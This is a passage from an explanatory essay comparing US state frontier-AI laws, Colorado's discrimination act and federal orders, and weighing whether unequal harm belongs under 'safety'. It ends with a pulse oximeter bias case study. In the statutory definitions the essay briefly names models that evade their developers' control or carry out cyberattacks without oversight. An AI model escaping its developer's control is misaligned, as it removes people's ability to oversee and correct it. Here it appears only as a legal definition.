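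The privacy group EPIC opposed the change. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the legislature removed "important safety and testing requirements", so EPIC counts precautions against discrimination as safety measures. EPIC also objects that many of the most likely users of these systems are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the new law. They could not sue under the 2024 act either.

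Supporters of the replacement can argue that discrimination was already illegal and that the 2024 act mainly added paperwork. That is reasonable where someone can prove discrimination, but proof usually requires comparing many decisions. The 2024 act would have made companies analyse the risk of discrimination before anyone complained. It is uncertain how much applicants would have gained, because the act also kept these assessments out of public records, so much would have depended on whether the attorney general asked to see them.

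### Catastrophic risk in the frontier laws

California passed the first state law on frontier models in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

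SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Either must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
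- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same definition and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as lost property. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that the state Senate passed has the same three conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted definition as virtually identical to those of the other two states.

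Legislators chose these numbers and changed them during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original act, which used the term "critical harm", also set it at 100. The final figure of 50 is far below the "thousands" in OpenAI's framework. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 members of one ethnic minority would clearly meet the final threshold.

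Hiring discrimination does not meet any part of this definition. In the example used to test OpenAI's criteria, a biased model cost a million people $20,000 a year each. The total of $20 billion a year is 20 times the property limit, but pay from a job someone was never offered is probably not "property", even though the laws include intangible property. The losses also come from many separate decisions, and ranking applicants unfairly is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

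### What frontier developers must do

Each law requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier framework. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describes its safeguards and summarises its risk assessments when it releases a model. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that major companies had already made such frameworks an industry practice. They wanted to make the reporting mandatory and more consistent, so they largely adopted the companies' view of which dangers matter.

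The laws also define a framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. If a large developer's policy covered discrimination, as NVIDIA's does, a state probably could not enforce that part under these laws.

The state laws differ mainly in their rules on reporting and checks. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours. An incident can qualify with fewer than 50 victims; for instance, a developer must file a report if it loses control of a model and one person is injured. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and so can Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law also takes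 effect on 1 January 2027 and is the first to require independent audits, which Latham & Watkins say begin in 2028.

None of the three laws prohibits the release of a dangerous model. New York's original act would have barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature dropped this ban in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should require developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

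These states therefore treat even catastrophic risk more as something to report than as a test to pass, although a developer that breaks its own published rules can be fined. The federal government has more direct ways to stop a release, including export controls.

The three states may still set the rules for the whole country. Lawmakers estimate that these states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, and a company is unlikely to write a different framework for each state.

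### A thousand deaths without an incident

The "single incident" condition has an odd effect on harms that are small for each person and common overall. Suppose hospitals use an AI tool to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and its mistakes add one death a year for every 10,000 patients. Across 10 million patients, that is

10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 extra deaths a year.

If the patients are spread evenly over 500 hospitals, each hospital has 20,000 of them and two extra deaths a year. The national total passes 50 in less than three weeks.

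The first condition is that a frontier model be involved. Most medical software uses far less than 10²⁶ operations in training, so the laws would not cover a purpose-built triage model, however many deaths it caused. A tool built on a frontier model could meet this condition, and its errors would materially contribute to the deaths. If someone had measured those errors, the risk would also be foreseeable.

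The laws do not define "incident". On the most natural reading, each wrongly ranked patient is a separate incident with one death, and the laws require 51. A lawyer could argue instead that all 1,000 deaths arose from a single incident, the release of a faulty version. The wording doesn't rule this out, especially if one update caused the errors.

Even if a court read "single incident" broadly, the triage tool would fall outside the definition, because the model must also have done one of the three listed things. The tool did not help make a weapon, and it did not escape anyone's control. If a nurse checks its rankings, it has meaningful human oversight. Even without a nurse, a human who made the same honest mistake would normally be negligent at worst, and negligence is neither murder nor assault. The deaths it caused would not be a critical safety incident either, since nobody lost control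 of the model.

By contrast, if a frontier model acting without human oversight hacked into the triage tool and scrambled its rankings, that would be a cyberattack, and a single attack that killed 51 patients would meet the definition.

The legal result under these laws also doesn't depend on who the 1,000 people are. It would be the same even if they all belonged to a group of one million patients, whose extra risk would then be one in 1,000, ten times the average.

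A practical argument for the condition is that a developer can recognise a cyberattack or an escape and report it within 72 hours, but one extra death per 10,000 patients is very hard to detect. If 1% of emergency patients would die anyway, a trial would need about 16 million patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The tool is used on fewer patients than that, so a law requiring developers to report such deaths might produce few reports.

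The difficulty is a weaker reason for leaving the harm out of the definition of risk, because a developer can test a triage tool on past cases without waiting for deaths. The duties in New York's act also add to those in other laws, and a triage tool may be a medical device that the FDA regulates. When the FDA weighs benefits against risks, it does not require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. It could count the 1,000 deaths, though it could also offset them against lives that the tool saves.

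### Federal opposition to state discrimination rules

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It singled out Colorado's act and told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws. The department had not published that review by late April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress, or pressure the state into changing the law itself.

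In the xAI case, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's act violated the Equal Protection Clause, the US Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment under the law. The department said the act would push companies to treat people differently by race or sex, because it required them to prevent unintended differences in impact, and that it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The exemption was narrower than the department's summary suggests. It covered the use of a system for the sole purpose of widening a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and did not mention choosing among them. A company could still have widened the pool by treating people differently, for example by advertising a job only to women.

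The department also claimed that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". A duty to equalise outcomes can have that effect, but a duty to reduce unequal error rates need not. Suppose a bank's model predicts defaults equally well for two groups, and one group really does default more often. The bank could refuse loans to the same share of each group only by applying different cut-offs or ignoring accurate predictions, which is the department's concern. The diagnostic tool, by contrast, misses 28% of disease in the smaller group, and detecting more of it would make its results more accurate. Colorado's definition could cover gaps in both outcomes and error rates, but only where the difference was unlawful, and a bank with a sound business reason might have had a defence.

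### Ideological bias in models the government buys

An earlier order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), uses "bias" in another sense. It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the American Founding Fathers.

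The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to keep out. It describes that ideology as including the distortion of facts about race or sex and changes to how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output. The description also includes discrimination by race or sex, so the order does address some unequal treatment. But adjusting a model to show more women as doctors may reduce bias as many fairness researchers use the term, while counting as added bias under the order.

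A hospital chatbot might give less accurate advice to Black patients because its training data contained few of them. This would be bias under the FDA's draft guidance, because it is a systematic error that affects a subset of patients. It could have been algorithmic discrimination under Colorado's 2024 act if the difference was unlawful and no exemption applied. The federal order's neutrality principle would not apply, because nobody has encoded an ideology in the chatbot. The order's truth-seeking principle covers wrong answers in general but does not require anyone to measure accuracy by group.

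Under the order, new federal contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles, and a supplier that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay the cost of removing its model. Suppliers can show compliance largely through documents, such as the instructions they give a model and their evaluation results. The order covers only federal purchases, but its vocabulary is also used elsewhere. The Justice Department used the phrase "ideological bias" in opposing Colorado's rules on private companies, and the federal standards institute wrote it into research agreements in 2025.

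## Arguments for counting unequal harm as a safety matter, and against

These competing rules reflect a dispute about which harms deserve the strictest treatment. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that extinction was not in the very distant future, and that once it happened "all these other issues cease to even matter". The same year, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of digital intelligence replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro (2026) quote both men in *Whose Safety?* to reject their view. They argue that nobody can achieve safety without addressing racism against Black people.

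### Worse harms and permanent ones

Simple arithmetic supports Tegmark and Hinton. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, more than most biased products could plausibly cause. Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the mistake, whereas a company can retrain a biased model.

The argument holds only if the chance of disaster is more than negligible, and many experts think it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments added no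 new safeguards. These figures summarise personal beliefs, not measured frequencies.

The same panel gave all 24 risks, including discrimination, a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with practical safeguards. That makes it harder to sort AI risks into catastrophic and ordinary ones. But the study's scale puts a million deaths on the same level as a $100 billion loss or grave damage to civil rights, so an expert could call discrimination catastrophic without expecting it to kill anyone.

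Those who favour a wide definition can accept that extinction is worse and still object to leaving out smaller harms. The FDA can block a device that could kill only a few people, and this doesn't imply that it underrates pandemics. Smaller harms can also be permanent. A company can fix a tool that missed someone's cancer, but the patient may already have died. Extinction differs in that it ends any chance of correction, which is a good reason for stricter checks before release. For other harms, relying on later correction works only if someone notices the errors, and average results can hide them.

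### Staff, money and political support

Institutions have limited resources, so they have to set priorities. An evaluation team that takes on loan decisions as well as pathogens will need different specialists, and without a larger budget it will do less of its original work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a wide definition would only end the automatic priority of work on catastrophes, not demote it. If that work prevented more harm than the alternatives, it would still come first, though they suspect it would not. Their reply fits a funder that compares projects on merit better than it fits an agency whose legislature adds a duty without adding staff. Some of the extra work takes little time, however. A manufacturer that has recorded its patients' sex and ethnicity can recalculate its results by group in an afternoon, although precise results may need a larger study.

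Critics of the narrow definition make the reverse complaint, that a focus on unlikely disasters takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention and found that people who encountered warnings of existential risk remained just as concerned about present problems. According to the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which quotes Hoes, the study's 10,800 participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of existential risk. The University of Zurich reports Gilardi's conclusion that the public needs to understand both kinds of risk.

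This result weakens the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. It doesn't settle how a company divides its testing budget, because worrying about two problems at once is easier than having engineers work on both.

A wide mandate may also be easier to attack, and an institute that handled both bias and bioweapons could lose support for its work on both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) acknowledge in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that researchers who stay out of the dispute may protect their funding from political polarisation. Recent American politics supports this, since the federal government fought Colorado's discrimination law in court and told agencies not to buy "woke" AI.

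However, a narrow mandate also has political disadvantages. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warned that people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures if they think safety is only about extinction. New York's frontier AI law covered only catastrophes, but negotiations with the governor still removed its ban on dangerous releases.

### Harms that an average hides

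Advocates of a wide definition emphasise that the harms are already documented. Silva and Oduro point to face analysis software that made more errors for some combinations of race and sex, a health algorithm in use that referred too few Black patients for care, and language models that showed prejudice against a dialect. But whether a harm has already occurred is a poor test of whether it belongs to safety, because much safety work aims to prevent accidents that have never happened. Documented harms are more useful in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe, technical work is easier to do and assess on existing systems, so researchers can find out whether a remedy for a known gap works.

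Another argument for a wide definition is that average risk can hide large differences between groups. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision making Charts* (2025) lists "differential access to safety" as a harm, with the example of a system that fails to detect pedestrians because of their skin colour. Two self-driving cars could injure the same number of people in total while exposing dark-skinned pedestrians to very different risks. Those pedestrians may also bear the risk without the benefit of ever riding in such a car. Saeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch across AI risks generally. Their experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for prevention.

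One difficulty with protecting every group is that the list of groups has no natural end. A regulator could divide people by race, sex, age, disability, region and every combination of these, and some small group would do badly by chance. Suppose a product works equally well for everyone, and a regulator tests it on 20 separate groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To make a subgroup standard fair, the regulator therefore has to name the groups in advance and allow for the number of tests, and any choice of groups will leave someone out. An aggregate standard avoids that choice, but it lets the largest group largely determine the result.

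### What the word "safety" changes

Silva and Oduro's most practical argument is that most frontier safety frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm, so they don't oblige a company to act when a model treats Black users worse. This is true of the frameworks, but the argument goes too far as a claim about institutions in general, because a rule's consequences matter more than whether it is called a safety rule. European authorities can order the recall of a system that endangers fundamental rights, under a law that lists those rights separately from safety. NVIDIA and Cohere include discrimination in their safety frameworks but set no score that would stop a release.

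Whether unequal harm is called a safety matter is most important where a company writes its own rules, because companies usually publish their conditions for release in their safety frameworks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a narrow definition of safety also makes "safety-washing" easier, since a developer can talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. A company could also safety-wash with a broad definition if that definition had no effect on what it did.

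Silva and Oduro also argue that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The frameworks and state laws only partly support this. They count deaths regardless of race, but they mostly leave out harm that builds up through many small decisions, which is how AI most often disadvantages minorities. Such rules can therefore give a minority less protection even if they never mention it.

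Defenders of a narrow definition reply that discrimination law already covers these decisions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee argued for keeping the subjects apart because automated decision systems are relatively simple tools that can repeat past bias, while frontier models have different capabilities and purposes and fail in different ways. This distinction is weaker now that vendors build hiring tools on frontier models.

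In *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a US federal advisory body, drew the opposite conclusion from existing law. It argued that because AI must not violate civil rights, federal agencies should set their risk tolerance accordingly. On this view, discrimination law sets the limit, and agencies use risk management to check systems against it before anyone gets hurt. Agencies would still have to define "unlawful" in terms they can measure.

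### Whether anyone can write a threshold

A rule that halts a release must specify what counts as failing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give a cybercrime example in which a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply. Catastrophic risk therefore has no easy threshold either, and companies measure capabilities as a substitute.

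Fairness poses a further problem. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument", according to which calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to implement. Even precise definitions of fairness can conflict, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The same relation holds for any test that sorts people into "flagged" and "not flagged":

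FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group that really has the condition the tool looks for.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really have it.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the condition whom the tool misses.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the condition whom the tool wrongly flags.

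Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the condition is more common in one of them.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of cases in each, yet a healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 20% would equalise the false alarm rates, but the tool would then flag 160 people wrongly and 160 correctly in that group, so only half of its flags there would be right. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

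The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company that makes COMPAS answered that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If high ratings were equally reliable and the tool failed to rate the same share of reoffenders high risk in each group, that difference alone would make Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The reoffending rates may be distorted if police arrest one group more readily than the other for the same conduct.

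Chouldechova's result shows that someone has to choose which gap matters most. A court worried about jailing people who would not reoffend might limit false positives, and a cancer clinic might limit missed cases. Institutions can still make that choice, but they can't derive it from mathematics.

The result still allows a regulator to limit several errors at once, because the conflict arises from demanding equality. For example, the regulator could require that in every group the tool wrongly flags no more than 25% of healthy people, misses no more than 25% of cases, and is right in at least 75% of its flags. The tool in the table would meet these limits in both groups. The same limits could be far too strict for a rare disease. If 1% of a group has the disease, a tool that misses 25% of cases and is right in 75% of its flags can wrongly flag only about 0.25% of healthy people.

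The FDA has proposed numerical limits on differences in pulse oximeter accuracy between skin tones, which shows that a threshold for unequal harm can be written for a product with a defined use. The claim that no threshold can be written is stronger for a general-purpose model, which may need a different limit for each of its uses.

### Levelling down

Limiting the gap between groups can do harm even when everyone agrees which gap to measure. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients. The developer first changes the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This produces more false alarms but finds more cancers, which is usually worthwhile. Eventually further changes would reduce accuracy too much, and some of the gap remains.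 The developer can still close it by changing uncertain predictions for white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients then go without follow-up, with no benefit to Black patients.

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off. It can happen unintentionally, because developers often look for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing uncertain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group all the way to the other's level. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they present, the software reached equality partly by helping the disadvantaged group and partly by making the advantaged group worse off. Developers usually report only the remaining gap between groups,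 so readers can't see that one group became worse off.

The objection does not apply to every loss. If an employer has ten jobs and gives women a fair chance at them, some men who would have been hired will not be, and their loss makes the women's gain possible. Missing a tumour in one patient, by contrast, does not help another. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept gap measurements as a warning sign, so their argument is against making equality the target.

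They propose "minimum rate constraints", which require an acceptable level of performance for every group. Under an 85% minimum, the maker of the diagnostic tool from the worked example would gain nothing by lowering the larger group's detection rate. The same rule would accept rates of 99% and 85%, so anyone who objects to inequality itself will find it too weak. It can also produce a kind of levelling down if no manufacturer can reach 85% for the smaller group, because banning the tool would then deprive the larger group of a good test. A regulator could instead allow sales only for use on the larger group, or temporarily set a lower minimum while requiring improvement.

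### Plain and weighted sums of harm

A minimum doesn't determine which improvement a manufacturer should make when it can afford only one. Suppose the maker of the diagnostic tool can raise detection either from 92% to 94% in the larger group or from 72% to 84% in the smaller group. If *r* is a sick patient's chance of going undiagnosed, adding up *r* for all 1,000 patients gives the expected number of missed cases. A simple weighted sum adds up *r*² instead, so that high individual risks count for more.

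| | Missed, larger group | Missed, smaller group | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 72 | 28 | 100 | 13.6 |
| Improve the larger group | 54 | 28 | 82 | 11.1 |
| Improve the smaller group | 72 | 16 | 88 | 8.3 |

The plain sum favours helping the larger group, while the weighted sum favours helping the smaller one. The weighted version resembles prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The minimum standard is closer to sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down serves the aims of neither.

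Defenders of the plain sum can object that the weighted choice leaves six more people undiagnosed. A missed cancer is also just as bad for a patient in either group, so it is not obvious why one should count for more. The best answer is that a safety rule governs risks before anyone knows who will be harmed, when patients in the smaller group face much worse odds. If they also have less access to other care, a missed diagnosis may do them more damage, which even a plain sum should count. The exact weight is a matter of judgment. If the manufacturer multiplied missed cases in the smaller group by a fixed number, its choice would change only if that number exceeded 1.5.

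Giving moderate extra weight to harms in disadvantaged groups does little to weaken the priority of extreme risks. If 1,000 deaths in a disadvantaged group each count five times, the total is 5,000, far below the 80,000 expected deaths from a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction. Weighting matters most when an institution compares harms of similar size, as medical regulators often do.

### Shared causes and common ground

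Harding and Kirk-Giannini also defend the wide definition on technical grounds. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text they learned from. In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify another shared problem, distribution shift, which occurs when the data a system processes in use differ from its training data. Safety researchers study how this shift reduces performance, while ethics researchers study how it reduces fairness. A chest X-ray model moved to a new hospital could have both problems.

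Safety measures can also cause unequal harm. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which toxicity filters and alignment training, meant to make models behave acceptably, harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these studies as ethics research, although the harm came from safety tools.

Harms that share a cause can still need different remedies. A model needs more data to understand a dialect it has rarely encountered, and removing bomb recipes from its training data will not help with this. Collaboration between the two fields has also been limited. None of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging them dealt with resistance to deliberate attacks, a central subject in safety research.

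If extreme risks have their own name, specialists can prioritize preventing extinction and still leave the word "safety" open to other harms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "existential safety" to mean preventing human extinction, and notes that many of its principles have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics.

*AI Safety for Everyone* proposes treating AI safety as part of the long tradition of making technology safe, as in aviation and medicine, while keeping existential risk as an important part of the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh based this proposal on a review of 383 papers, many of which dealt with practical problems such as noisy data and attacks on models. Unequal performance is not among the eight types of risk in their review. A classifier can handle noisy data well and still miss far more cases in one group than in another.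 Widening AI safety beyond existential risk to include ordinary engineering problems would therefore not be enough to bring in distributional harm.

Their later study recommends "critical bridging", in which the two fields work on shared problems without pretending to agree about everything. It accepts that separate communities can preserve a useful variety of approaches. But if one team handles fairness and another handles alignment, neither may take responsibility for problems that involve both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and say that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. Either arrangement could work for a toxicity filter if a single evaluation measured how much abuse gets through and how many harmless messages in each dialect the filter blocks, with a limit on both.

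## Measured gaps: the pulse oximeter

The FDA's proposed rules for pulse oximeters show how a limit on the gap between groups can become a condition for selling a product, and how slowly. Researchers first reported problems with the devices in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Medical Brief's reprint of a 2025 article by Michael Lipnick and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. The FDA first proposed limits on the gap in January 2025, and they are still a draft.

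A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Small errors matter because decisions often depend on fixed cut-offs. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, covers oxygen at home for patients whose saturation is below 88% and accepts an oximeter reading as evidence (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*). A patient whose true saturation is 87% could lose that coverage if the device reads two points too high.

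### How light becomes a reading

The device shines red and infrared light into the finger and measures how much comes out. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and less infrared, so the balance between the two colours depends on saturation. The signal also pulses, because each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger. For each colour, the oximeter divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then it compares the two results:

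R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

The oximeter converts R into a saturation using a curve that the manufacturer derived from tests on volunteers. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.80 gives a reading of 90%.

Melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs red light more strongly than infrared. It does not pulse, so in theory it weakens the pulsing and steady parts of each signal by the same proportion and cancels out. In practice it does not cancel completely, partly because each light source emits a range of wavelengths and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones. Blood under dark skin therefore receives a slightly different mix of light, which a calibration curve derived mostly from light-skinned volunteers will not account for.

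Putcha and colleagues tested the effect on Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and pale skin that can be compared at the same oxygen level. Under dark skin, the absorption of red light changed less as oxygen fell. If pigment reduced R from 0.80 to 0.74 in this way, the textbook formula would give 91.5% instead of 90%. The experiment supports pigment as a cause, but it used a purpose-built sensor on animals. Lipnick and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about why pigment seems to affect only some commercial oximeters.

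### Tests on healthy volunteers

In a laboratory desaturation study, healthy volunteers breathe air with progressively less oxygen while researchers compare the oximeter's readings with arterial blood samples. The volunteers' oxygen saturation falls to about 70%, far lower than doctors would knowingly leave a patient. Manufacturers summarise the errors as Arms (accuracy root mean square), the square root of the average squared difference between the reading and the blood test. Arms combines the mean error, or bias, with the random spread around it.

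The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing at least ten people, including two people or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, with "darkly pigmented" skin. Manufacturers pooled everyone's results, and an Arms of 3% or less was generally acceptable. Suppose an oximeter had no mean error in eight light-skinned volunteers but read four points too high in two dark-skinned ones, with a random spread of 1.8 points in both groups. Its Arms would be √(0.2 × 4² + 1.8²), or about 2.5%, and it would pass. Because this is an aggregate standard, including two dark-skinned people does little to prevent a device with a large error in their group from passing.

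*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports desaturation tests of 34 oximeters, using groups of at least 24 people. Eleven devices read higher, relative to the blood test, in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. The other 23 did not, so measuring oxygen with light does not inevitably produce the gap.

These studies control oxygen levels well but leave out sick people. As *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* notes, researchers can ethically lower oxygen this far only in healthy people, who don't have the anaemia or poor circulation common in intensive care. Poor circulation appears to affect accuracy a great deal. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* describes an experiment by Gudelunas and colleagues on volunteers, some of whom had both dark skin and weak blood flow to the finger. In that subgroup, the arterial value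 was below 88% while the oximeter showed 92% to 96% in 30.2% of readings from a Masimo device and 7.9% of readings from a Nellcor device. Manufacturers commonly warm volunteers' hands before the test, according to Lipnick and colleagues. This improves blood flow and may hide such errors.

### The 2020 hospital comparison

In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that brought the problem to wide attention. They searched hospital records containing both an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test for occult hypoxaemia, low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses. They defined it as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. The records came from patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital in early 2020 and patients in intensive care at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

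| | Michigan | 178 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 1,333 | 7,342 |
| Black patients | 276 | 1,050 |
| Pairs of measurements | 10,789 | 37,308 |
| Occult hypoxaemia, white patients | 4% | 6% |
| Occult hypoxaemia, Black patients | 12% | 17% |

The sample sizes come from HealthDay's *Pulse Oximeter Readings May Be Inaccurate in Black Patients* (2021) and the rates from a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). In both samples, a reassuring reading was about three times as likely to be dangerously wrong for a Black patient.

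These rates are shares of reassuring readings, not of patients with low oxygen. If Black patients in these hospitals had low oxygen more often, their rate would be higher even with an equally accurate device. The same base-rate problem complicates comparisons of tools for predicting crime. A difference in base rates probably doesn't explain a threefold gap on its own, but hospital records can't rule out that it contributes. The records also list race instead of skin colour, often don't identify the oximeter, and include only patients whose doctors ordered a blood test.

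Later studies of patient records mostly agree with Sjoding's result. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, Parr and colleagues reviewed 15 studies with 207,464 patients. They found that Black patients were 67% more likely than white patients to have occult hypoxaemia, as summarised in *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025). The absolute difference was roughly three percentage points. Parr and colleagues judged the evidence on patient outcomes insufficient for firm conclusions, though patients with occult hypoxaemia fairly consistently did worse.

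*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, found that a normal oximeter reading was less reliable for Black patients than for white patients, even when an earlier reading had closely matched a blood test. This suggests that one check against a blood test is a weaker reason to trust later readings when the patient is Black.

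### Studies designed to measure skin colour

In 2022 the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco, began a study to separate the effect of skin pigment from other causes of error, such as poor blood flow. The FDA's *Prospective Clinical Study of Pulse Oximeter Errors in Adult Hospitalized Patients* describes the plan, in which staff would take both measurements at the same time and measure skin colour directly. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports the results of the study, called EquiOx. The researchers collected 1,760 pairs of measurements from 631 intensive care patients, 14% of whom had dark skin.

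The oximeter usually read too low, by a median of 1.7 percentage points. Dark skin raised the reading by 0.5 points compared with light skin, so on average the device was slightly closer to the true value for dark-skinned patients. But readings that are too high can hide low oxygen. These made up 20% of the total and were more likely in patients with dark skin, low oxygen or weak blood flow. The overall root-mean-square error (Arms) was 3.9%, above the 3% that the FDA accepts in laboratory tests.

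*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), a larger British study, explains how a small average difference can have serious effects. It tested five inexpensive fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to Covid-19 patients to use at home. Patients were to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less and go to an emergency department at 92% or less. The researchers recruited 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including many with darker skin, and analysed 11,018 pairs of measurements.

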